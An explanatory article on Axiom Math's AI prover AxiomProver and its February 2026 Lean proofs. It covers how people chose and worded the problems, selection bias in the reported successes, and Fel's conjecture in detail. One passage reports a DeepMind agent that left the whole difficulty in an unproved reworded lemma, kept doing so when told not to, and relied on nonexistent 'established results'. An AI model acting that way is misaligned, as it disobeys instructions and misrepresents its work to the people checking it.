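# What AxiomProver did and what mathematicians did in Axiom's February 2026 results

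## The four results and how AxiomProver was run

In early February 2026 Axiom Math, a start-up in Palo Alto, California, posted four mathematics papers whose central proofs came from AxiomProver, an AI system the company is developing. AxiomProver takes a mathematical statement and tries to prove it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. One of the papers addresses a question that a mathematician had already answered in 1947, although press reports counted all four questions as newly solved open problems, meaning that they had no known answer in the literature before.

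Mathematicians at Axiom, among them the number theorist Ken Ono, picked the problems, put them into words and later wrote the papers. AxiomProver's share of the mathematics in between varies from paper to paper.

### The four papers

A numerical semigroup is the set of all totals that one can pay using a fixed set of coin values that share no common factor. Only finitely many amounts, called gaps, cannot be paid. In 2022 Leonid Fel conjectured a formula that relates certain algebraic quantities of such a set to its gaps. *Fel's Conjecture on Syzygies of Numerical Semigroups* (Chen, Cummins and colleagues, 2026) proves it.

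Also in 2022, Dawei Chen and Quentin Gendron published results on k-differentials, objects that give a surface a flat geometry with cone points. Some of those results depended on an unproved statement about counting pairs of whole numbers. *Parity of k-differentials in genus zero and one* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves the statement, so the geometric results now hold without the assumption.

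Ernst Kummer introduced regular primes in the nineteenth century and proved Fermat's Last Theorem for every exponent that is a regular prime. A prime $p$ is regular if it divides none of the numerators of the Bernoulli numbers $B_2, B_4, \dots, B_{p-3}$, which are part of a sequence of fractions. *Almost all primes are partially regular* (Chen, Cummins and colleagues, 2026) proves that almost every prime satisfies this condition over an initial stretch of the sequence.

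A square-free number is not divisible by any perfect square above 1. Some square-free numbers are dead ends, meaning that adding a digit to the end always produces a number that is not square-free. *Dead ends in square-free digit walks* (Chen, Cummins and colleagues, 2026) shows how rare dead ends are.

| Paper | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues on Fel's conjecture | For every numerical semigroup $S$ and every $p \ge 0$, an explicit formula gives the quantity $K_p(S)$ from the gaps and the coin values | Proved, with the theorem in Lean; a later version thanks anonymous referees |
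| Chen and colleagues on k-differentials | For odd $k \ge 3$ and any $n$ such that neither $n$ nor $n+1$ shares a factor with $k$, the number of certain pairs, $N_k(n)$, is even exactly when $\lfloor (k+1)/4 \rfloor$ is even | Proved; the Lean proof covers one lemma of the argument; the July 2026 version thanks a referee |
| Chen and colleagues on regular primes | For any fixed $\alpha > 1/2$, almost every prime $p$ divides no numerator of $B_{2k}$ with $2 \le 2k \le \sqrt{p}/(\log p)^{\alpha}$ | Proved, with the main theorem in Lean; new as far as the authors know |
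| Chen and colleagues on dead ends | In every base the dead ends make up a fixed proportion of the whole numbers, with an explicit formula; in base 10 it is about $1.317 \times 10^{-9}$ | Correct, with the theorem in Lean, but already known from 1947; the authors will not submit the paper to a journal |

### Axiom Math and its people

Carina Hong, who appears in the papers as Letong Hong, founded Axiom in March 2025, according to VnExpress' *Legendary US mathematician Ken Ono*. She had graduated from MIT and won the Morgan Prize for undergraduate research in mathematics and a Rhodes Scholarship. The Standard reports that she left a doctorate in law and mathematics at Stanford to run the company, whose legal name is Axiom Quant Inc. Axiom announced its plans in October 2025, when investors put in $64 million at a valuation of $300 million, as SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Axiom gets $64M to develop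 new knowledge with advanced mathematics* (2025) reported. A second round in March 2026, the month after the four papers, raised another $200 million at a valuation of $1.6 billion.

Ono had been a research mathematician for about thirty years when he joined. He has not resigned from the University of Virginia: on his university page Ono describes himself as on leave from the Marvin Rosenblum chair of mathematics, and Ono's CV dates his post as Axiom's founding mathematician from December 2025. Hong is a former student of his. In an interview, Physics Today's *Ken Ono feared AI. Now he trains it* (2026), he explained that he cannot write the code himself. He writes internal papers for the engineers and helps them understand how mathematicians go about their work. He draws a salary close to his old one and holds shares in the company. (The magazine first printed that he had no equity, and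 corrected this after Ono clarified.)

Ono is an author of all four papers, and AxiomProver is not listed as an author of any. Three of the papers have 21 authors each, listed alphabetically, with marks that distinguish five mathematical contributors (Evan Chen, Kenny Lau, Seewoo Lee, Ono and Jujian Zhang) from the engineers and from two principal investigators, Hong and Shubho Sengupta. The paper on k-differentials has five authors, and only Dawei Chen, at Boston College, is from outside the company. Nearly all the published information about what the system did in these four cases therefore comes from people who work for its maker, although anyone can download the Lean files and check them.

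The February papers are early work by Axiom's present standards. By December 2026, Axiom's *Selected publications* included the extended Riemann hypothesis for totally real fields, a large class of number systems.

### Lean, its kernel and Mathlib

A theorem in Lean has the form `theorem name : statement := proof`. The part before `:=` fixes what the theorem claims, and the part after it is the argument, written as code. When someone compiles the file, Lean passes the argument to its kernel, a small program that applies the rules of logic one step at a time and rejects the whole proof if any step fails. Lean also has a great deal of machinery for finding steps and tidying up equations. That machinery can be as complicated as its programmers like, because nothing it produces counts until the kernel accepts it. (The kernel is software too. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, published a post-mortem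 in August 2026 on a bug that had affected its soundness, meaning its guarantee that it accepts only valid proofs.)

The kernel checks the proof only against the statement as typed, which may differ from what the person who typed it meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives the example that for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n \ge 3$, $a^n + b^n \ne c^n$. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, and it compiles in Lean. But the natural numbers in Lean include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false and Lean would reject any proof of it. The danger is a mistake that leaves the statement true but easier to prove than the intended one, because Lean would accept a proof of it.

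New proofs build on Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics that people have already formalised in Lean. Formalising mathematics means writing it in a language that a proof checker can verify. Human experts review additions to Mathlib, so mathematicians can generally trust that its definitions, such as that of a prime number, are the usual ones. The writer of a new proof has to supply whatever Mathlib lacks, and Lean requires details that a person would skip. In Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), an account of the system's answers to an undergraduate mathematics contest, a lemma stating that a certain quantity is positive takes more than 60 lines, though a human reader would call it simple.

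Finding a proof, formalising it and checking it are three different jobs. Finding means coming up with an argument that works, which mathematicians have always done in ordinary language. Formalising means writing that argument in Lean, and it can take an enormous amount of work even when the proof is already known. Checking the finished Lean file is mechanical. In October 2026, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups, which about 100 mathematicians had proved across some 15,000 pages. Engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce about 43.1 million lines. The work led to repairs and one new result in group theory, but the main theorem was decades old. In the February papers, by contrast, AxiomProver had to find arguments as well as formalise them, and for k-differentials it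 found more than it formalised.

### What went into a run and what came out

A run is one attempt by AxiomProver, from receiving its input files to returning its output files. The set-up hardly varied across the four papers. People supplied a statement of the problem in plain mathematical language and a file named `.environment` with the single line `lean-4.26.0`, which fixed the version of Lean. (Lean changes quickly, and a proof that compiles under one version may fail under the next.)

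Two of the runs had a third input, a file named `task.md` with a one-line instruction. For Fel's conjecture, the instruction was to state and prove the conjecture in Lean. For dead ends, it was "Read dead-ends.tex." The run on regular primes had no task file. For k-differentials, `task.md` contained the problem statement, which was a single lemma because, in an earlier phase, the system had already produced the overall argument from the conjecture alone.

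AxiomProver then returned two files. `problem.lean` contains the formal statement, with the definitions and the theorem but no proof, and `solution.lean` contains the formal proof. So in these runs the system translated the problem into Lean as well as solving it. In an appendix to *A sum formula for finite subspaces in function fields* (2026), Ono and Zhang call such automated translation from ordinary mathematics into verifiable code "autoformalisation". AxiomProver writes `problem.lean` only if nobody gave it a formal statement at the start, according to the appendix to *Chebyshev quotients, Demazure multiplicities, and Dyck-path models* (2026).

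Splitting the output this way lets a reader inspect the statement and have a program check the much longer proof. Kenny Lau explains how in an appendix to *A quadratic form generalization of rational dinv* (2026). The reader pastes both files into AXLE, a free Lean tool from Axiom, which checks that `solution.lean` proves the theorems that `problem.lean` leaves unproved and does not change any definitions.

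Axiom's *Proof of Concept* (2026), the company's blog post on Fel's conjecture, states that after the run began, its staff gave no hints, added no helper lemmas and did not patch the Lean code. Axiom described this as "zero human involvement". Chen and colleagues say much the same about the Lean run on k-differentials. A system that works this way is autonomous within a run, but people may have done a great deal before the run began or after it ended. People also wrote some of the files that accompany the system's output, such as the scripts of worked examples for Fel's conjecture and for k-differentials, though neither script was an input to a run.

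### What is public about the inside of the system

Axiom has published little about how AxiomProver works. In the public repository for the contest answers, Axiom describes it as an "autonomous multi-agent ensemble theorem prover", which means that several AI agents work on a problem together. The repository does not explain how they divide the work. In January 2026 the company promised a technical report.

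In Lean provers of this generation, a language model commonly writes a proof, Lean tries to compile it, and the model uses the error messages to revise the proof until it compiles. Axiom's description of the Fel run is compatible with this process: the system translated the statement, generated intermediate lemmas and chained them together, with Lean checking each step. ZenML's *Formal Verification and Verified AI for Mathematical Reasoning at Scale* (2025) adds that Axiom starts from existing large models, trains them further on Lean data by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for success), and has the system repeatedly break goals into smaller ones. ZenML's account is a third-party summary, so it deserves less weight than Axiom's own documents.

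The best figures on effort come from the Putnam competition of December 2025. AxiomProver solved all twelve problems, eight of them by the end of the exam and the rest over the following days. Each problem took between 43 and 518 minutes and used between 249,000 and 21 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The proofs were 340 to 2,054 lines long. For research problems, the only figure is Ono's remark in Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* that some complete proofs took roughly 24 hours. The February papers don't give times or costs, or report how many other problems AxiomProver tried and failed to solve, so it is hard to judge its reliability from the four successes.

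### Five stages

A result goes through five stages before publication, and more than one of them involves both people and software. Axiom's January post described the division of labour as "humans pose problems, machines find proofs", which is a fair first approximation.

Each result required choosing a problem, stating it, and finding a proof. People wrote the plain-language statement, deciding which definitions to include and whether to include the answer, and AxiomProver wrote the formal version from it. AxiomProver also did the central work in finding the proof in all four papers, although how much it had left to find depended on how much the wording had already settled.

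Lean's kernel checks that the formal proof proves the formal statement, but a person has to read that statement and judge whether it matches the problem. Where the Lean proof covers only part of an argument, as with k-differentials, people have to check the rest by hand.

The last stage is writing up the result. A Lean file is almost unreadable as an explanation, so the mathematicians had to work out what the code was doing and explain it in the form journals expect. Five journals have accepted such papers, according to Axiom's count in Axios. All four papers state that people wrote the text without AI, after the system had returned its solution.

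## How people chose and worded the problems

People chose and worded all four problems, but they found them in different ways. How much they left for the system to do also varied with the wording. For the dead ends problem, the system had to find the formula as well as prove it.

### Where the problems came from

Dawei Chen needed the statement on k-differentials for his own theorems. Some k-differentials have an invariant called spin parity, which is either even or odd. His 2022 results with Gendron give a rule for computing it on spheres and doughnuts, the two simplest kinds of surface, but the rule depends on a counting statement for which they had only numerical evidence. Chen and colleagues report in their acknowledgements that he brought the statement to Ono's attention at the Joint Mathematics Meetings in January 2026. The proof was public about a month later.

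Ono had a longer history with Fel's conjecture. Fel had introduced a family of polynomials, written $T_0, T_1, T_2, \dots$, and made three conjectures involving them. Tewodros Amdeberhan, Fel and Ono proved the two that concern the polynomials themselves by connecting them with series that Srinivasa Ramanujan wrote in his Lost Notebook about a century ago. The third conjecture, about numerical semigroups, where the polynomials originated, remained open. Axiom hardly needed to search the literature for this problem, since Ono, its founding mathematician, had just written a paper with Fel on the same polynomials. Chen and colleagues thank Amdeberhan and Fel for discussions.

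The dead-ends question grew out of a 2024 paper in which Steven J. Miller and four coauthors asked whether one can start from a square-free number and keep adding digits forever so that every number along the way is square-free. They conjectured that one can, but this was still unproved in February 2026. To support the conjecture, they used a random model in which each longer number is independently square-free with probability $6/\pi^2$ (about 0.61). The model implies that about 5 numbers in 100,000 are dead ends. Chen and colleagues took up this side issue, asked for the true proportion, and extended the question from base 10 to every base. They relied on the 2024 paper for prior results, and so missed L. Mirsky's 1947 answer.

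Nobody outside Axiom seems to have posed the primes question in the form AxiomProver received. Chen and colleagues introduce it with the words "We ask whether". They cite older work as motivation, including K. L. Jensen's 1915 theorem that infinitely many primes are irregular and Carl Ludwig Siegel's conjecture that about 39% of primes are. But they credit no one with the question, and they say the theorem is new to the best of their knowledge.

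Axiom Math described the question differently in *Primes*, a blog post about the result. It said it had given the system "an open problem", and in the subtitle it referred to "A 350-year-old question". That question is Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor finished proving in the 1990s. An open problem usually means one that somebody has stated and others have had a chance to try. Judging by the paper, the authors thought up this question themselves. The theorem is no less true or interesting for that, but nobody had tried and failed to answer the question before AxiomProver answered it.

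### Within reach of Mathlib

Axiom gave five reasons for picking Fel's conjecture. It was unsolved and not trivial, it involved several branches of mathematics, it was rigid enough that a neat formula ought to exist, recent work had made its polynomials topical, and a Lean proof looked feasible with Mathlib as it stood. Chen and colleagues return to the last reason in their paper, explaining that they did not want to worry about gaps in Mathlib. The only reason they give for choosing the problem about dead ends is that it was "within reach of today's Mathlib".

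This filter is stronger than it may sound, because a complete Lean proof has to supply every definition and textbook fact that Mathlib lacks. The primes paper handles a classical bound on the denominators of Bernoulli numbers in a line or two, with a reference. AxiomProver used more than 1,000 of the roughly 3,500 lines in its Lean file to prove the same bound, by the count of Chen and colleagues.

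The k-differentials team met the same obstacle after AxiomProver had found its argument. Part of the argument depends on two classical lemmas, one due to Eisenstein and the other to Gauss and Schering, which would have taken extra work to formalise in Lean. The team wanted to test the discovery of new proofs rather than "library building", so they did not ask for the lemmas and had AxiomProver formalise a different part.

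So the filter favours problems that can be stated with basic objects (whole numbers, remainders, primes, power series), even if the subject around them is advanced. A conjecture about the geometry of k-differentials could fail because of its definitions, even if its proof were short. Fel's conjecture concerns syzygies, which are relations among relations in an algebraic structure, and a full treatment would need a lot of machinery. It passes only because the quantity $K_p(S)$ can be defined from the coefficients of a single polynomial, without mentioning syzygies. Chen and colleagues concede that this definition is "somewhat ad hoc", but it is enough for the proof.

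Lean users looked into how much of the library the proofs draw on in Nguyễn's *AxiomProver solves an open problem* (2026), a discussion thread. For Fel's conjecture they got the list down to four Mathlib files, of which the most specialised is the one on Bernoulli numbers. For another of Axiom's proofs, apparently the one on k-differentials, they needed seven, which cover finite sums, remainders and routine algebra. (Each file brings in others that it depends on, so the true footprint is larger.)

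Other systems show a similar bias, even when nobody chose the problems to suit the library. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran a Google DeepMind AI system on hundreds of open problems. Its successes clustered in combinatorics, convex optimisation and number theory, where Mathlib is mature and problems often split into manageable pieces.

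Axiom has since partly worked around this difficulty. Several of the papers it lists for September 2026, including one about shuffling cards by swapping neighbours in a circle, have Lean proofs that assume published theorems instead of proving them. This makes it possible to work on more areas of mathematics, but Lean no longer checks the whole argument.

### What the wording settled

AxiomProver received each problem with the definitions it needed. For Fel's conjecture, people supplied definitions of a numerical semigroup, its gaps, the polynomial mentioned above and $K_p(S)$, along with the defining properties of the $T_n$. Choosing the definitions also determines where the proof has to start, and can be a large part of the work.

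The k-differentials problem is the clearest example, because no geometry was left in it. Take an odd number $k \ge 3$ and a whole number $n$. Then $N_k(n)$ is the number of pairs of positive whole numbers $(b_1, b_2)$ such that

- both are at most $(k-1)/2$,
- their sum is at least $(k+1)/2$, and
- $b_2$ and $nb_1$ leave the same remainder on division by $k$.

For $k = 5$ and $n = 1$, the only such pair is $(2, 2)$, so $N_5(1) = 1$. Under the conjecture, this number has the same parity as $\lfloor (k+1)/4 \rfloor$, which is also 1 here. Anyone who can do arithmetic with remainders can understand the question and test small cases. Chen and Gendron had reduced a problem about surfaces to this question in 2022.

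While AxiomProver was looking for a proof, Chen and colleagues withheld the 2022 paper, the geometric background and any hint about method. The proof turned out to depend on Jacobi symbols, a classical tool for arithmetic with remainders. If a person had suggested them, the system could not be credited with the idea.

People also had to decide whether to include the answer in the problem. For Fel's conjecture they gave the entire formula, and for k-differentials they gave the rule for odd and even. The primes statement specified how far along the sequence of Bernoulli numbers to go and how fast the exceptions become rarer, up to an unspecified constant. They withheld the answer only for dead ends, where they asked the system to "Determine, with proof, the constant", although AxiomProver could tell from this wording that there was a constant to find.

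When a problem's statement includes the answer, the prover doesn't have to guess it or decide which way to argue. In the DeepMind experiments, the formal statement could contain a blank for the answer. For problem 125 in the standard catalogue of Paul Erdős's problems, the agent had to choose between "true" and "false" before it could prove anything. By contrast, AxiomProver was told to prove Fel's conjecture.

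The primes statement may have given away something about the method too. Siegel's 39% comes from assuming that a prime $p$ divides each Bernoulli numerator with probability about $1/p$. On that assumption almost every prime should be regular over any initial stretch much shorter than $p$ itself. The theorem stops far earlier, a little below $\sqrt{p}$. A simple count explains why:

- Multiply together the numerators of $B_2, B_4, \dots, B_{2m}$. The product has at most a constant times $m^2$ different prime factors.
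- Every prime that fails the condition up to $m$ is one of those factors.
- There are about $X/\log X$ primes up to $X$, so the failures are negligible if $m^2$ is much smaller than $X/\log X$.
- With $m = \sqrt{X}/(\log X)^{\alpha}$, that happens exactly when $\alpha > 1/2$.

This is exactly the range in the theorem. Whoever wrote the statement seems to have already had this count, or something close to it, in mind. That is an inference from the form of the statement, but it fits the remark by Chen and colleagues that the methods are standard for experts in analytic number theory. Although AxiomProver still had to find and prove every step, somebody had probably chosen the statement so that a standard argument would prove it.

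A problem's wording can also lead an agent to a correct proof of the wrong statement, as it did for Tsoukalas and colleagues. They found that two Erdős problems used the word "density" ambiguously. Their agent proved the versions with the ordinary meaning. People then changed "density" to "lower density" in one problem and "upper density" in the other, and the agent solved those as well. It also solved a problem of the mathematician Ben Green for real-valued functions, and Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued ones.

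Axiom's people made a much smaller slip of this kind in the lemma on k-differentials. They included conditions on common factors that the proof turned out not to need. AxiomProver marked these conditions as unused, which led to a slightly stronger lemma.

People have given AxiomProver looser instructions since February. Axiom says that in the autumn people asked it to formalise and improve a theorem by Lech Mazur on the Collatz conjecture, a puzzle about repeatedly halving or tripling numbers, and that it worked out the improvement itself without being told which bound to aim for.

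### Four successes out of how many?

The four proofs show that AxiomProver can solve problems like these, but readers can't work out its success rate without knowing how many problems Axiom tried. The same four papers could have come from four attempts, a 100% success rate, or from 400, a 1% rate.

People selected problems twice. Before the runs they picked ones they expected to be feasible, and afterwards they wrote up ones the system had solved. Chen and colleagues mention further "internal experiments" on the primes theorem, in which they gave AxiomProver extra resources. One of these improved the theorem by showing that the unspecified constant can always be 10. They don't say how many experiments they ran. The company's later tally in Axios lists five papers accepted by journals, eight preprints and six papers on the way, but it doesn't give the number of failures. For the Putnam competition,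 by contrast, the organisers set the twelve problems and Axiom reported on every one.

Of these problems, the k-differentials one is the least likely to have been chosen because it suited Lean. Dawei Chen chose it because his theorems depended on it. It would still help to know how many other conjectures Ono's colleagues brought him that month.

It is also unclear how hard Fel's conjecture was to prove. Timothy Chow, a contributor to Nguyễn's thread, pointed out that perhaps nobody except Fel had worked on it. If so, the four years it went without a proof are little evidence of its difficulty. Mathematicians also disagree about how much the conjecture matters.

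The DeepMind study is useful here because it does report its failures. From a catalogue of more than 1,200 Erdős problems, the team took all 353 that then had a formal statement in a public repository. Their agent gave up on a problem after 3,000 sessions of work on the proof. It solved nine, or about 2.5%, including two that had been open for 56 years.

That figure is not an estimate of AxiomProver's success rate, because the systems differ and nobody had screened the Erdős problems for feasibility. The study does show how much the rate depends on who picks the problems. Tsoukalas and colleagues also ran the agent on 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, where many entries include unproved observations, and it proved 44 of them, about 9%. In a small set of algebraic geometry problems, it solved two of the four that were open. That sample is tiny, but it most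 resembles Axiom's situation, in which experts chose a handful of problems for the system. If DeepMind had published only four of its nine Erdős proofs, without mentioning the 353 problems, readers would have seen something very like Axiom's February papers.

Cost estimates also depend on whether failed attempts are counted. Tsoukalas and colleagues put the computing cost at a few hundred dollars per solved problem, but say this excludes the considerable expense of finding out which problems were tractable. If each of the 353 attempts cost \$300, an illustrative figure, the total would be about \$106,000, or nearly \$12,000 per solution. The real figure could well be higher, because unsuccessful searches ran until they hit the limit.

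These rates also go out of date quickly. The team had used an elaborate agent because, when they planned the study, simpler ones did poorly on competition problems. They later gave the nine solved problems to a basic agent with little more than a language model and Lean's error messages. It solved all nine, though at greater cost on the hardest. The team attributed this partly to better language models.

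They also looked at a sample of the failures. Often the agent had left the whole difficulty in one unproved lemma that was the original problem slightly reworded, and it kept doing this even when told not to. In other cases it relied on "established results" that did not exist. Lean detects both errors, so neither could have been in Axiom's finished proofs. But a mathematician deciding whether to bring a conjecture to AxiomProver would want to know how often its runs fail in these ways, and the February papers describe only runs that worked.

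## Fel's conjecture, proved from a written statement

Fel's conjecture is the clearest case of AxiomProver going from a written statement to a checked proof. People supplied the definitions and the formula, and the system translated them into Lean and proved the formula. The proof is short enough to follow from start to finish, so readers can see what the system had to find.

### Gaps and the Hilbert series

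With coins worth 3 and 5, one can pay 3, 5, 6 and every amount from 8 upwards, as well as 0, but not 1, 2, 4 or 7. The payable amounts make up the numerical semigroup $\langle 3, 5 \rangle$, and the other four numbers are its gaps. In general, $S = \langle d_1, \dots, d_m \rangle$ is the semigroup with coin values $d_1, \dots, d_m$. The gaps enter Fel's formula through their power sums,

$$G_r(S) = \sum_{g \text{ a gap}} g^r,$$

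so $G_0$ is the number of gaps and $G_1$ is their total. For $\langle 3, 5 \rangle$ these are 4 and 14.

The other side of the formula comes from algebra. The Hilbert series of $S$ has one term $z^s$ for each payable amount $s$. For $\langle 3, 5 \rangle$ it begins $1 + z^3 + z^5 + z^6 + z^8 + \cdots$. The series never ends, but one can always write it as a fraction,

$$H_S(z) = \frac{Q_S(z)}{(1 - z^{d_1}) \cdots (1 - z^{d_m})},$$

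in which $Q_S(z)$, the Hilbert numerator, is a polynomial.

The numerator corrects for double counting. Expanding $1/((1-z^3)(1-z^5))$ gives one term for each way of paying, so $z^{15}$ appears twice, once for five 3s and once for three 5s. Multiplying by $1 - z^{15}$ leaves each payable amount once, so $Q_S(z) = 1 - z^{15}$. With coins worth 4, 5 and 6, the two basic coincidences are $5 + 5 = 4 + 6$ and $4 + 4 + 4 = 6 + 6$. The numerator is $1 - z^{10} - z^{12} + z^{22}$, where the last term adds back what the previous two subtract twice when both coincidences occur in the same amount. These coincidences and the relation between them are the syzygies, with degrees 10, 12 and 22.

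### The formula

Fel took power sums of these exponents too. Define $\mathbb{C}_n(S)$ by multiplying each coefficient of $1 - Q_S(z)$ by the $n$th power of its exponent and adding up. For coins 4, 5 and 6 this gives $10^n + 12^n - 22^n$, which is 0 when $n = 1$. Fel proved in 2017 that the sums vanish in this way for every semigroup as long as $1 \le n \le m - 2$, and found a simple expression for $n = m - 1$. From $n = m$ onwards the gaps start to matter. He rescaled those later sums to get

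$$K_p(S) = \frac{(-1)^m \, p!}{(m+p)! \; d_1 \cdots d_m} \, \mathbb{C}_{m+p}(S), \qquad p \ge 0.$$

The remaining ingredient is the family of polynomials $T_0, T_1, T_2, \dots$, whose inputs are the power sums of the coin values, $\sigma_k = d_1^k + \cdots + d_m^k$. The first few are

$$T_0(\sigma) = 1, \qquad T_1(\sigma) = \frac{\sigma_1}{2}, \qquad T_2(\sigma) = \frac{3\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2}{12}.$$

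In general $T_n(\sigma)$ is $n!$ times the coefficient of $t^n$ in the series

$$A(t) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} \frac{e^{d_i t} - 1}{d_i t}.$$

Write $T_n(\delta)$ for the same polynomial with $\delta_k = (\sigma_k - 1)/2^k$ in place of each $\sigma_k$. Fel's conjecture is that, for every numerical semigroup and every $p \ge 0$,

$$K_p(S) = \sum_{j=0}^{p} \binom{p}{j} \, G_j(S) \, T_{p-j}(\sigma) + \frac{2^{p+1} \, T_{p+1}(\delta)}{p+1}.$$

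The left side comes from syzygies, while the right side needs only the gaps and the coin values. (The powers of 2 are cosmetic. They cancel the ones in the definition of $\delta_k$.)

Fel, who works in the civil engineering department of the Technion in Haifa, found the formula by spotting a pattern. In *Genera of numerical semigroups and polynomial identities for degrees of syzygies* (2020), he explained that he had worked out $K_0$ to $K_3$ by successive substitution and $K_4$ to $K_6$ with Mathematica. Going further ran into "enormous technical difficulties", but he recognised the polynomials that kept appearing in his answers. He had first met them in his 2017 work and had just described their properties in *Symmetric polynomials associated with numerical semigroups* (2020). So he guessed that the pattern continued for every $p$. The guess dates from a preprint of December 2020, which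 appeared in a proceedings volume in 2022.

### Checking it on 3 and 5

For $S = \langle 3, 5 \rangle$ there are $m = 2$ coins with product 15, and $1 - Q_S(z) = z^{15}$, so $\mathbb{C}_n(S) = 15^n$. At $p = 0$ the definition gives

$$K_0(S) = \frac{15^2}{2! \cdot 15} = \frac{15}{2}.$$

The formula gives $T_0(\sigma) \, G_0(S) + 2 \, T_1(\delta)$. The first term is 4, the number of gaps, and the second is $\delta_1 = (3 + 5 - 1)/2 = 7/2$. The total is $4 + 7/2 = 15/2$, as expected.

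This case uses only the number of gaps, so $p = 1$ is a better test. The definition gives $15^3/(3! \cdot 15) = 37.5$. In the formula, the $j = 0$ term is $4 \times 4 = 16$, the $j = 1$ term is $G_1 = 14$, and the last term is $2 \, T_2(\delta) = 7.5$. These three terms also add up to 37.5.

With two coins $a$ and $b$, the numerator is always $1 - z^{ab}$, and the case $p = 0$ gives $G_0 = (a-1)(b-1)/2$. This is the well-known formula for the number of gaps, usually credited to the nineteenth-century mathematician J. J. Sylvester. Fel's formula extends it to any number of coins and to higher power sums, although the numerator is harder to compute with three or more coins.

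### The proof, step by step

Chen and colleagues start from the fact that every whole number is either payable or a gap. Let $\Phi_S(z)$ be the polynomial with one term $z^g$ for each gap $g$. Then

$$\Phi_S(z) + H_S(z) = 1 + z + z^2 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-z}.$$

Write $P_S(z)$ for the product $(1 - z^{d_1}) \cdots (1 - z^{d_m})$, so that $H_S = Q_S/P_S$. Substituting and rearranging gives

$$Q_S(z) = \frac{P_S(z)}{1-z} - P_S(z) \, \Phi_S(z).$$

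Fel had started from the same identity in 2020. To extract the power sums, he differentiated it repeatedly and set $z = 1$. But differentiating $z^k$ this way gives products $k(k-1)(k-2)\cdots$ rather than powers of $k$. He had to convert these products into powers using coefficients called Stirling numbers, then solve for $\mathbb{C}_m, \mathbb{C}_{m+1}, \dots$ one after another. The expressions grew with each step, so he stopped at $K_6$.

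The new proof replaces $z$ by $e^t$ before doing anything else. A term $z^k$ becomes

$$e^{kt} = 1 + kt + k^2 \frac{t^2}{2!} + k^3 \frac{t^3}{3!} + \cdots,$$

and the powers of $k$ appear by themselves. A series of the form $\sum a_n t^n / n!$ is called the exponential generating function of the sequence $a_0, a_1, a_2, \dots$. After the substitution, each part of the identity is one of these, up to a simple factor:

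- $1 - Q_S(e^t)$ is the exponential generating function of the sums $\mathbb{C}_n(S)$.
- $\Phi_S(e^t)$ is the exponential generating function of the gap power sums $G_n(S)$.
- $P_S(e^t)$ equals $(-1)^m d_1 \cdots d_m \, t^m A(t)$, and $A(t)$ is the exponential generating function of the $T_n(\sigma)$.
- $P_S(e^t)/(1 - e^t)$ equals $-(-1)^m d_1 \cdots d_m \, t^{m-1} B(t)$, where $B(t) = \frac{t}{e^t - 1} A(t)$ is the exponential generating function of $2^n T_n(\delta)$.

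The claim about $B(t)$ holds because subtracting 1 from every power sum $\sigma_k$ has the same effect as removing a coin of value 1. Such a coin would contribute the factor $(e^t - 1)/t$ to $A(t)$, so removing it means dividing by that factor. The algebra works even though $S$ usually has no coin of value 1.

Substituting all four into the identity gives

$$1 - Q_S(e^t) = 1 + (-1)^m d_1 \cdots d_m \left( t^{m-1} B(t) + t^m A(t) \, \Phi_S(e^t) \right).$$

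Now compare the coefficients of $t^{m+p}$ on the two sides. On the left, the coefficient is $\mathbb{C}_{m+p}(S)/(m+p)!$. On the right, apart from the factor in front, there are two contributions. The coefficient of $t^{p+1}$ in $B(t)$ is $2^{p+1} T_{p+1}(\delta)/(p+1)!$. The coefficient of $t^p$ in $A(t) \, \Phi_S(e^t)$ is

$$\frac{1}{p!} \sum_{j=0}^{p} \binom{p}{j} \, G_j(S) \, T_{p-j}(\sigma),$$

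because multiplying two exponential generating functions always produces a sum with binomial coefficients. Multiply through by $p!$ and divide by $(-1)^m d_1 \cdots d_m$. The left side turns into $K_p(S)$, the right side turns into Fel's formula, and the proof is complete.

For $\langle 3, 5 \rangle$ and $p = 0$, this amounts to comparing coefficients of $t^2$. The coefficient is $225/2$ on the left side, which is $e^{15t}$, and $15 \times (7/2 + 4) = 225/2$ on the right.

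The proof must eliminate the Hilbert series $H_S$ before replacing $z$ by $e^t$, because substituting into the series would give the constant term $1 + 1 + 1 + \cdots$. Once $H_S$ is gone, everything in the identity is a polynomial (including $P_S(z)/(1-z)$, since the division is exact), so the substitution is valid.

Chen and colleagues wrote the preprint's proof themselves, using the Lean proof as their reference. They call it a "streamlined derivation", and a mathematician can read it without looking at any code. Lean did not check their text, and the preprint contains at least one error. In its list of examples, the coefficient of $G_1$ in $K_3$ has a 12 in the denominator where Fel had a 4. Fel's version is correct, because the formula gives $3 \, T_2(\sigma)$ for the coefficient. The error does not affect the proof.

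### What went in and what came out

The public repository, AxiomMath/fel-polynomial, holds the files from the run, along with a script of worked examples.

| File | Who wrote it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| `Fel_Conjecture.tex` | People | The conjecture in ordinary mathematical language, with the definitions it needs |
| `task.md` | People | "State and prove Fel's conjecture in Lean." |
| `.environment` | People | `lean-4.26.0` |
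| `problem.lean` | AxiomProver | The formal statement |
| `solution.lean` | AxiomProver | The formal proof |
| `examples.sage` | People | Code for the worked examples in the paper |

The choice of definition for $T_n$ can make the problem easier, although none of the definitions in the first file is a hint about method in the usual sense. Fel originally defined these polynomials by adding and subtracting $n$th powers of the sums of every subset of the variables and dividing by a suitable factor. A prover that starts from this definition has to discover the series $A(t)$. If $A(t)$ is given in the definition, the prover can see both its factors $e^{d_i t} - 1$ and the factors $1 - z^{d_i}$ in the denominator of the Hilbert series, so replacing $z$ by $e^t$ is a natural thing to try. Axiom's post introduces the $T_n$ as polynomials "defined by a generating function", so AxiomProver probably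 started from the easier definition.

AxiomProver still had to turn the written statement into a proof without help, and to write the formal statement. Whether the formal statement captures what Fel meant is a separate question.

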